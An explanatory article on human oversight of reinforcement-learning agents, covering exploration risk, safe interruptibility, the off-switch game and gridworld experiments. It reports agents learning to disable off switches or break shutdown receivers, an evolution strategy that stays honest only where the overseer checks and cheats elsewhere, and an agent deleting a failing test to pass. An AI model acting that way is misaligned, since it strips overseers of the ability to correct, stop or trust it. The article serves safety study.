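# Human oversight of reinforcement-learning agents while they explore: intervention, audit trails and their limits

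## How reinforcement-learning agents explore, and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, without being shown the right answer. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play board and video games, to control robots, and to tune large language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

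Reinforcement learning depends on mistakes, but some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once. One safeguard is to have a person, the overseer, watch the agent while it learns. The overseer can prevent, correct or stop the agent's actions, much as a safety driver can take the wheel of an experimental self-driving car. A record of what the agent did and how the overseer responded lets other people check both afterwards.

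### States, actions, rewards and policies

The learning system is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own practice, gives the example of a robot arm learning to grasp. The state contains camera images, joint angles and force readings, the action is the next motor command, and the reward might be 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise.

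Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. At the start it knows neither the transitions nor the rewards and has to learn them by acting. Harm doesn't affect what the agent learns unless it changes the reward. If a robot arm's only reward is 1 for a grasp, denting the table doesn't reduce that reward.

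A language model that uses tools fits the same loop, except that it sees only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training such agents, splits the state into the condition of the environment and the interaction so far. The agent acts by replying in words or by making a tool call, such as a command that edits a file. At the end of the episode, a program checks the outcome and returns one of two reward values. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text, which leaves the environment unchanged, from structured actions, which query tools or change something. On this account, a tool call is the counterpart of a motor command. The distinction is less clear in practice because text can also do harm. Microsoft's chatbot Tay reproduced thousands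 of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

### Why a learner tries harmful actions

An agent that always picks the action with the best record can get stuck with a mediocre one because it never learns how good the others are. So it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know well. In ε-greedy selection, the simplest method, with probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the best record, and with probability ε it takes a random one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method and notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn.

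*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that a learner without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. This applies to "model-free" learners, which do not predict how the environment will respond; learners that do predict have some advantage. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a simple example with two actions, one with unbounded positive reward and one with unbounded negative reward, which the agent cannot tell apart beforehand. The agent can only guess, and replacing random choice with a cleverer exploration rule would not help, because the agent can find out which action is which only by trying one.

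Safe exploration methods therefore draw on outside knowledge. Designers may specify a known safety constraint in advance, supply a fallback action they know to be safe, let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, or start it off with human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators or demonstrations are enough. In many tasks that involve people, human behaviour can't be simulated accurately, and a policy copied from demonstrations can deviate from the human's behaviour in unsafe ways or learn catastrophic behaviour in later training. A human overseer is another source of outside knowledge, and is flexible because a person can often recognise a catastrophe that no one defined beforehand.

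An agent that keeps taking random actions can keep trying unsafe ones, even after it has learned that they are bad. Suppose an agent repeatedly reaches a state with four actions, one of them unsafe, and on 10% of visits it picks among all four at random with equal probability. Each visit then carries a 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 chance of an unsafe try from random exploration, which gives about 25 such tries in 1,000 visits. Learning does not lower this rate, because it changes only what the agent does on the other 90% of visits. The chance of at least one unsafe try passes one half at the 28th visit, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 without one is about 1 in 100 billion.

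Designers can lower ε as training proceeds. If ε is 1 on the first visit, ½ on the second and 1/*t* on the *t*-th, the expected number of random unsafe tries in 1,000 visits falls from 25 to about 1.9, with about 0.7 expected in the first ten. The total still grows without limit, though very slowly. It has to, because the standard proofs that such agents find the best policy assume that they keep trying every action. Lowering ε this way helps little if the overseer will not accept the unsafe outcome even once.

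Language-model agents usually explore by sampling instead. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and training draws several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. One common method, described in *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), scores each rollout by comparing its reward with those of the others in its group. Training then makes the better rollouts more likely. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a destructive command, 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each will produce about 64 such commands. Unlike a fixed ε, this probability can fall during training, but only if the reward reflects the damage. For example, an agent that passes its check by deleting the failing test still receives the full reward.

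### On-policy and off-policy learning

Many agents learn by estimating action values. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it in a given state, which depends on how the agent acts afterwards. On-policy learning estimates values for the agent's current behaviour, including its random exploratory actions. Off-policy learning estimates values for a different policy, often the one that always takes the best action, and uses the agent's actual behaviour only as data.

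Suppose the best action in the four-action state is worth 10, two other safe ones are worth 8 each, and the unsafe one is worth −100. Q-learning, the standard off-policy method, values the state at 10, the value of its best action. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, averages over the actions the agent actually takes, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.025 × (10 + 8 + 8 − 100) = 7.15. If both methods value another state at 9, the Q-learning agent prefers the four-action state and the Sarsa agent prefers the other.

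The same thing happens in a well-known grid exercise. The agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and ε is set to 0.1. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but its random steps keep sending it over. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both end up on the short path.

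When a person regularly overrides an agent in a particular state, on-policy value estimates include the effect of those overrides. Off-policy estimates can avoid this if the training data record the action the machine actually carried out. If the data instead pair the dangerous action the agent proposed with the good result of the safe action that replaced it, the dangerous action will look harmless to either kind of learner, unless a penalty offsets that result.

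Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that someone else chose, so they are well suited to human corrections. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a training system for real robots, stores data from human takeovers both with the demonstrations and with the agent's own experience. For language models, Zhang and colleagues list PPO and GRPO (the group comparison described above) among the on-policy methods.

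### Four points at which a person can act

The earliest point at which a person can step in is before the agent acts. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues tried on Atari video games, the overseer stands between the agent and the environment and sees the state and the proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Blocking can prevent even the first catastrophe, but the environment has to wait or run slowly enough for a human to react. That is possible for most tool calls but not for a walking robot in mid-stride. The overseer must also recognise the danger from the proposal alone, and a safe substitute must exist at that moment. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it would avert it, and they note that some driving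 catastrophes are locally avoidable and others are not. A driver can usually brake for a pedestrian in a slow street, but on sheet ice the decision that mattered may have come a minute earlier. Doing nothing is not always safe either, for example when a car stops in the fast lane.

While the agent is acting, the overseer can take over the controls and later hand them back. In HG-DAgger, a method for teaching a robot by correction, the supervisor chooses when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger uses measures of novelty and risk to choose. *UniIntervene++* observes that most such systems still leave the operator to watch, time the takeover and supply the correcting movement. It proposes a second learning agent for these jobs, with the human as a backstop. Takeover needs more skill than blocking, because the person must perform the task as well as spot a bad move, and it needs unbroken attention.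 Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, names fatigue, delay and cost as the limits on how long and how widely people can do this. Delay alone can make a takeover too late, because an arm that moves at half a metre per second covers half a metre while the operator takes one second to react.

After the action, the overseer can penalise it or show the agent what it should have done. People can do both from a recording, without fast reactions. RLIF, another robot-training method, gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person steps in, so the person's correction does not have to be near-perfect. But a penalty comes after the harm and works only through learning. In the four-action example, it would make the agent stop preferring the unsafe action but would not reduce the 25 random tries.

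The bluntest measure is to stop the run and perhaps roll it back. Stopping requires a condition in which the machine can safely rest. Rolling back can mean restoring the policy or restoring the world, and people easily confuse the two. Engineers can restore an earlier saved copy of the policy on any kind of system, but they can't always restore the world. Luo and colleagues compare digital with physical systems and find that digital snapshots are often restorable, whereas physical damage may outlast any restoration of the software. Even in a digital system, restoring a snapshot reverses only changes to what the snapshot covers, so restoring a test server does not recall an email that the agent has sent.

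Each kind of intervention calls for its own entry in the log.

| Point of action | What the log should hold | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking beforehand | State, proposed action, verdict, substitute | Count dangerous proposals and look for missed ones |
| Takeover | When control passed each way, and to whom | Separate the agent's performance from the person's |
| Correction or penalty | Original reward, new reward, the step concerned | Check what the training rewarded |
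| Stopping or rollback | Time, reason, copy restored, outside effects | Find the last sound copy and list the harm that remains |

The proposed action is the log entry a designer could most easily leave out. If an overseer had blocked all 25 unsafe tries in the example, the agent would look perfectly safe in a log of executed actions alone. Saunders and colleagues stored every state and proposed action, along with whether the action was blocked, and used these records to train a blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions.

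### Approval, supervision and preference feedback

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If someone must approve each action, the agent stops until they respond, which causes delay, but if someone only supervises and can intervene, the agent carries on and nobody stops it from doing harm. Approval is also harder to scale, because an approver must decide on every action and a supervisor only on those that look wrong.

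As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gain experience, they more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports figures from Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions rise from roughly 5% of turns to roughly 9%. The newsletter interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, which it may be. However, the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users should have stepped in, and those who reach 750 sessions are presumably people for whom the tool has worked well. The figures also come from a product in use, where the agent doesn't immediately learn from a bad action that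 causes damage.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These pauses are useful, but the agent's own policy determines when they happen, so they are a poor check on faults in that policy.

Another way for people to step in is to rate outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, engineers train a second model to predict those judgments, and training then optimises the policy against this reward model. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT's training this way. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a single-step decision process, in which each episode consists of one prompt and one response. Raters see an answer only after the model has produced it, so they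 cannot prevent or undo it. Their ratings make similar answers more or less likely later, through a reward model that also scores outputs no person has read.

Retzlaff and colleagues write that while an agent learns, people give evaluative feedback, advise on actions, state preferences, provide demonstrations and disallow certain actions. Only disallowing an action prevents the agent from taking it. The other methods influence what the agent learns, so any effect comes on a later attempt.

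## Theory: what being interrupted teaches the agent

Blocking an action prevents it on that occasion, but the agent also learns from being blocked. If interruptions cost reward, the agent may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, or to disable the switch they use. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives conditions under which a learner does neither. Newspapers reported the paper as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues call that description misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the kill switch, which is technically easy to install.

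Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so they treat interruptions as a disturbance the agent should learn nothing from. In practice, people often interrupt an agent because its reward function leaves something out, and the theory handles that case poorly.

### Interruption as a change of policy

An interruption could be described as an event in the environment, like a gust of wind. Orseau and Armstrong describe it instead as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. An initiation function I(s), between 0 and 1, determines when an interruption begins, for example when a robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a signal. An interruption policy π-INT determines what the machine does meanwhile, such as stepping back or stopping. A number θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step *t*. If the agent's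 own policy is π, the machine follows

INT(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π-INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

When θₜ I(s) is 0.9, for instance, the machine follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and the agent's own policy otherwise.

θₜ is not the frequency with which people press the button. It is the chance that a press works, and the theory needs it to stay below 1 during learning. An overseer who always blocked a certain action in a certain state would end the repeated exploration on which the proofs rely. So θₜ has to approach 1 slowly. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient sets the exploration rate to ε = c / log *t* and the interruption probability to θₜ = 1 − c′ / log *t*, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, about one press in seven fails at step 1,000, and one in fourteen still fails at step 1,000,000. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer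 but slows exploration wherever people interrupt. Whether θₜ can rise faster without losing the guarantee is a question the paper leaves open.

A safely interruptible agent must, in effect, end up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Suppose that interruptions stop for good at step *t*, and compare two futures from the situation the agent has reached, one following its learned policy and the other following the best possible policy. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the gap in value between these futures shrinks to zero as *t* grows. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

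### The warehouse robot

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, a Q-learning agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The Sarsa update is

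Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the machine actually takes next, even if a person chose it. The Q-learning update contains no a′, so the person's choice has no effect on the value of the step that led there.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting gives a reward of 0.6. Going outside gives no reward, but once there the robot can carry a box in for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it back in.

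Ignoring discounting, carrying a box is worth 1 and returning is worth 0 for both agents. On half its trips the Sarsa agent's next action is to carry a box, and on the other half the overseer forces it to return, so its estimate for going out settles at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays in. The Q-learning agent values going out by the best next action, which is always to carry, so its estimate is 1 and it keeps going out. As long as the interruptions continue, it averages only 0.5 a trip, less than the 0.6 the Sarsa robot gets from sorting. The designer accepts that loss because carrying boxes is the more important job and the robot isn't responsible for the rain.

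A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the robot act differently. The robot's own policy outdoors is to carry, so the estimate for going out returns to 1, apart from the effect of occasional exploratory moves.

All this depends on treating the interruption as a change of policy. Suppose instead that the engineers treat the rescue as part of the environment, so that going out leads half the time to a dry yard and half the time straight back to the warehouse with no reward. Going out is then worth 0.5 to the Q-learning agent too, so it stays in. Only the description of the event in the training data has changed. The same happens if the log records the robot's proposed action as the one it took. "Carry" then earns 1 in half its entries and 0 in the rest, so its value drops to 0.5,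 and the value of going out drops with it.

### What the proofs leave out

Two assumptions behind the Q-learning proof are poorly suited to settings where an action can be catastrophic. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, including the actions the overseer most wants to block. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so no action can do permanent damage. The theorem therefore covers interruptions where mistakes can be undone, such as when a robot is caught in the rain.

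Orseau and Armstrong also consider worlds where mistakes can be permanent, using an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment but is too demanding for any real computer to run. The agent works through a list of possible worlds, acts optimally for the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random. With small modifications, it satisfies the weaker version of the definition. They present this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that high ability and indifference to interruption can coexist. However, the definition compares futures only from the situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that has wrecked its surroundings can still pass if it makes the best of what remains.

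### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car loses a little reward for driving too close but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can still override his own car, but he no longer dares to brake, even when he needs to because of snow. Giving each car its own safely interruptible learner would not solve this, because the behaviour of Adam's car is part of the environment that Bob's car learns from.

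No single policy is best for one agent when the others keep changing, so El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the comparison with an optimal policy. Their "dynamic" version of safe interruptibility has two conditions. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from exploring indefinitely, and the next update must not depend on the interruption probability, given the current estimates, state and action. Q-learning agents that observe everyone's actions satisfy both conditions, because each can attribute a result to the combination of actions that produced it.

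When agents see only their own actions, interrupting one distorts what another learns, even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1, and its overseer's interruptions also force it to play 1. If agent A plays 0, it earns the reward only when B is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring. This has probability (1 − θ) × ε/2, where θ is the probability that B is interrupted and ε is its exploration rate. At ε = 0.1, that is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. A's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on how often people interrupt B.

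El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by sending every agent a signal whenever any agent has been interrupted, and by deleting those steps from the training data. Deletion is safe under their model because interruption depends on the situation and never on how the step turned out. But human overseers often intervene when they see things going wrong. If they interrupt a robot only when it reaches a particular state, and the engineers delete those steps, it will look from the remaining data as if the robot never reaches that state.

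### Tests in small simulated worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this on a small grid. To reach a goal worth 50 points, the agent must pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. Each step subtracts 1 point and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an interrupted episode scores about −100. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button off the direct route. Two neural-network agents were trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts.

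Rainbow did so only after two changes. Leike and colleagues altered the code so that, during an interruption, Rainbow learned from the action the agent carried out instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. They also turned off a standard Rainbow feature that learns from several consecutive rewards at once, because it introduces some on-policy behaviour. An engineer who relied on the label "off-policy" and installed Rainbow as published would have had neither change.

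Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't reliably predict how it responds to interruption. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This covers a blocked action, a damaged motor, and an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting it run. In this setting, Q-learning solves the problem as if no modification existed, and so does Safe-Sarsa (which the paper calls Virtual Sarsa), even though it is on-policy. Ordinary Sarsa, or Empirical Sarsa, anticipates modifications at later steps but ignores them at the present one. It may therefore avoid states where people interrupt, but it won't disguise the action it is about to take.

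Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward do both. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, an evolution strategy, which scores whole policies by their total reward and shifts its search towards the better ones. In their main experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, the overseer runs its policy in the simulation and, if it cheats there, aborts the real task with a penalty of 3. The table shows what each algorithm learned in this experiment, in a version of the off-switch grid, and in another grid containing a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The average rewards follow from the experiment's rules, which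 send the agent to the task it did not choose in 10% of episodes.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would cheat, aborted | 0.6 | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Honest | Cheats | 2.7 | Disables it | Avoids |

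A consistently honest policy would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only where the overseer looked, and all 100 training runs ended this way. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning arguably preferable despite its very low score, because the overseer catches it every time and so learns that the reward function is faulty. Someone reading only a list of interventions would see constant trouble from the Q-learning agent and none from the evolution strategy's final policy.

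The agent doesn't have to consider the oversight in any single decision for this to happen. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's diagram to show explicitly that the agent makes each decision from the state alone, without observing the modification. The search process, which is outside the agent, adapts the policy to the overseer by keeping whatever scores well. Engineers can do the same without meaning to. If they train many Q-learning robots for the warehouse and keep the one with the highest recorded reward, they will favour a faulty robot that stays in and earns 0.6 over a sound one that goes out and averages 0.5.

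### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods, which include A2C, PPO and GRPO, adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. They make an action more likely when high rewards followed it, and those rewards reflect any interruptions that occurred. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and Leike and colleagues list the basic policy gradient as not safely interruptible.

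The warehouse example shows how the bias arises in the group comparison that GRPO uses. In a group of eight attempts, the agent might sort in four and go outside in four, with the overseer interrupting two of the trips. Each sorting attempt earns 0.6, each uninterrupted trip earns 1 and each interrupted trip earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.55. Each sorting attempt is 0.05 above the mean, while the trips average 0.5, which is 0.05 below it. Training therefore makes sorting more likely.

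Deleting the two interrupted attempts would reverse the result, because the two remaining trips outdoors both scored 1. Deletion works here because the rain fell at random. If the overseer had interrupted the two attempts because the robot was about to hit someone, deleting them would remove the only evidence against going out. Leike and colleagues mention another proposal, by Riedl and Harrison, in which the episode continues in simulation after an interruption so that the agent learns from the result it would have had without the interruption. This requires the simulator to be accurate in the situations that led someone to step in.

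Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment on REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method. The agent chooses among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, but the less likely the policy makes an option, the more often the environment carries it out. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored this modification, put all their probability on the best option and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy exploited it by favouring the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the best two options and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour precisely to later work. A designer who trains with policy gradients thus has no theorem for predicting how the agent will respond to being overridden, and A2C's behaviour on the grid suggests that it may learn to resist.

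### Indifference and correction pull apart

An indifferent agent does not improve when people interrupt it. Suppose an overseer brings a Q-learning robot in because rain ruins its electronics, but the reward function does not account for that damage. The robot will keep walking into the rain, so someone will have to supervise it for as long as it runs. The usual remedy is to penalise the agent for each interruption, as Saunders and colleagues did in their Atari experiments, but the penalty restores the motive to avoid interruption that indifference was meant to remove.

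The warehouse robot now has a third option. It can break the receiver that picks up the shutdown signal and then go out undisturbed. Breaking the receiver subtracts 0.1 from its reward, so this option has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Whenever the overseer interrupts, the robot receives a penalty of −1 instead of the reward.

| Learner | Sort | Go out | Break the receiver, then go out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
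| Sarsa, no penalty | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Break it |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | Go out |
| Q-learning, penalty charged to the executed action | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | Go out |
| Q-learning, penalty charged to the proposed action | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | Break it |

If the log assigns the penalty to the executed action, the penalty falls on returning to the warehouse, which was the safe action. Carrying keeps its value of 1, so the robot learns nothing useful. If the log assigns the penalty to the proposed action, carrying earns 1 or −1 equally often, so its value falls to 0. The robot has then learned from the correction, but also that breaking the receiver is worth 0.9. Letting it see the weather before it leaves only partly helps. On dry days it goes out and leaves the receiver alone, but on wet days breaking the receiver is still worth 0.9, compared with 0.6 for sorting.

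A designer can also penalise sabotage. In this example, any penalty above 0.3 makes sorting the better choice on wet days. Leike and colleagues suggest teaching the agent, through a learned reward function, that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. The agent would then have to recognise every form of disabling, including ones that nobody demonstrated, such as tailgating Adam's car, which disables his brake without touching it.

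Langlois and Everitt's two grids show the same conflict without any penalty. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. The learner either takes changes to its actions into account or does not, and it cannot tell an overseer's override from self-inflicted damage. Designers can, and they can record the effects of whisky as part of the environment and the override as part of the policy. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy would do in the current state, which rules out an overseer who judges the policy as a whole.

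Planned interruptions raise a related difficulty. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that stops for an hour at two o'clock every night. People would want it to put down what it is carrying at five to two, but an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted will not do that. They suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

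One way around the conflict is to let the agent learn from the overseer's decision without being penalized for it. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. In a note titled *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI, an institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, described his work with Orseau as a new angle on making agents corrigible. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues took a different approach, giving the agent the goal of serving a person's interests while leaving it unsure what those interests are.

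In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. Suppose the robot believes that U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A perfect overseer allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot gains 0.4 by leaving the person able to switch it off, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

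Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Waiting would not have this advantage if the switch went off at random. A random shutdown half the time would cut the value of the action from 0.2 to 0.1.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whichever way the action would turn out, waiting is worth

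0.6 (1 − e) − 0.4 e = 0.6 − e

and once e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better to act without asking. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, it prefers to wait only while e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.9 the overseer may err 10% of the time. At p = 0.99 the limit is 1%, and whether people can meet that standard is a matter for measurement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

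Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the person lets the action proceed and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The derivative dπ/dU measures how closely the person's decisions follow the real value of the action. The robot waits when Δ is positive, so greater uncertainty and a more discerning overseer both favour waiting. Their own example of a case where it should not wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what to do, and a toddler with an off switch would only make the trip more dangerous.

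### Objections to the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot makes worse choices if designers keep it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot too certain about what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the game as one in which the person sends signals about their preferences and the robot estimates them. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be sufficient.

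Another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's verdict is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, give up k units of utility to find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. That would be worth 0.6 − k, which is better than waiting whenever k is smaller than e. An agent that can investigate easily would have little reason to consult a fallible overseer.

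The game also lasts for only one decision, and both Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the signalling-game paper name longer interactions as future work. Longer interactions matter because a single approval can be enough to make the robot stop asking. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.6 and an overseer who errs 10% of the time approves the action. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. If the same action comes up again, the robot will tolerate an error rate of only 7%, which is below the overseer's 10%, so it prefers to act without asking.

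A defender of the approach can reply that a good assistant behaves this way, since people don't want to approve the same harmless action every day. Unequal stakes also give the robot more reason to ask. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one −100 instead of −1. For a robot that is 99% sure the action is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Waiting for the overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.79, so the robot keeps asking. An agent that accurately judges how bad a catastrophe would be has good reason to consult even a fallible person.

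That reply depends on the robot's beliefs being right, and the overseer is there partly in case they are wrong. A robot might be 99% sure that an action is good when actions of that kind are good only 60% of the time. If gains and losses are again 1, the robot calculates that acting is worth 0.98 and deferring to the same overseer is worth 0.89, so it acts without asking. It earns 0.2 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 0.5.

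## Theory: what can be guaranteed with an imperfect overseer

In the off-switch game, an overseer's errors are weighed against expected gain, so a large enough gain can offset a rare disaster. An overseer who will not accept even one disaster needs a guarantee about disasters, not just about expected gain.

The strongest guarantee is that no catastrophe will ever happen. It requires a correct description of everything that can go wrong and a safe action in every situation the agent can reach. A weaker guarantee limits the probability of a catastrophe over a whole training run, say to 1%. This requires knowing how often danger arises and how often the protection fails, for every policy the agent passes through as it learns. The weakest guarantee limits an expected cost, such as one dented table per hundred episodes. Engineers can check it by averaging measured costs, but an agent can stay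 within the limit and still cause a catastrophe every week.

### How rare misses add up

Suppose the agent makes K dangerous proposals during training, and each has a chance m of getting past the overseer. The chance that the overseer stops the first is 1 − m, the chance of stopping the first two is (1 − m)², and so on:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − m)^K

With m = 0.001 and K = 1,000, the chance of no catastrophe is about 37%, so an overseer who catches 99.9% of dangerous proposals will probably let at least one through. Raising that chance to 99% over the same 1,000 proposals requires an m of about 0.00001, or one miss in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to a trained blocker.

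The formula treats misses as independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that assumption. They multiply together the chance of getting through each step given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The product is always the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the factors can differ from step to step. If an overseer sleeps through one training run in 1,000 and misses nothing in the others, the average miss rate is 0.001, yet at least 99.9% of runs pass without a catastrophe.

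An overseer's miss rate can rise as the agent learns. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of dangerous proposal, and the overseer catches and penalises 999 of them but never recognises the last. The miss rate starts at 0.1%. As training removes the other 999 kinds, the unrecognised kind makes up a growing share of the dangerous proposals, and the miss rate climbs towards 100%.

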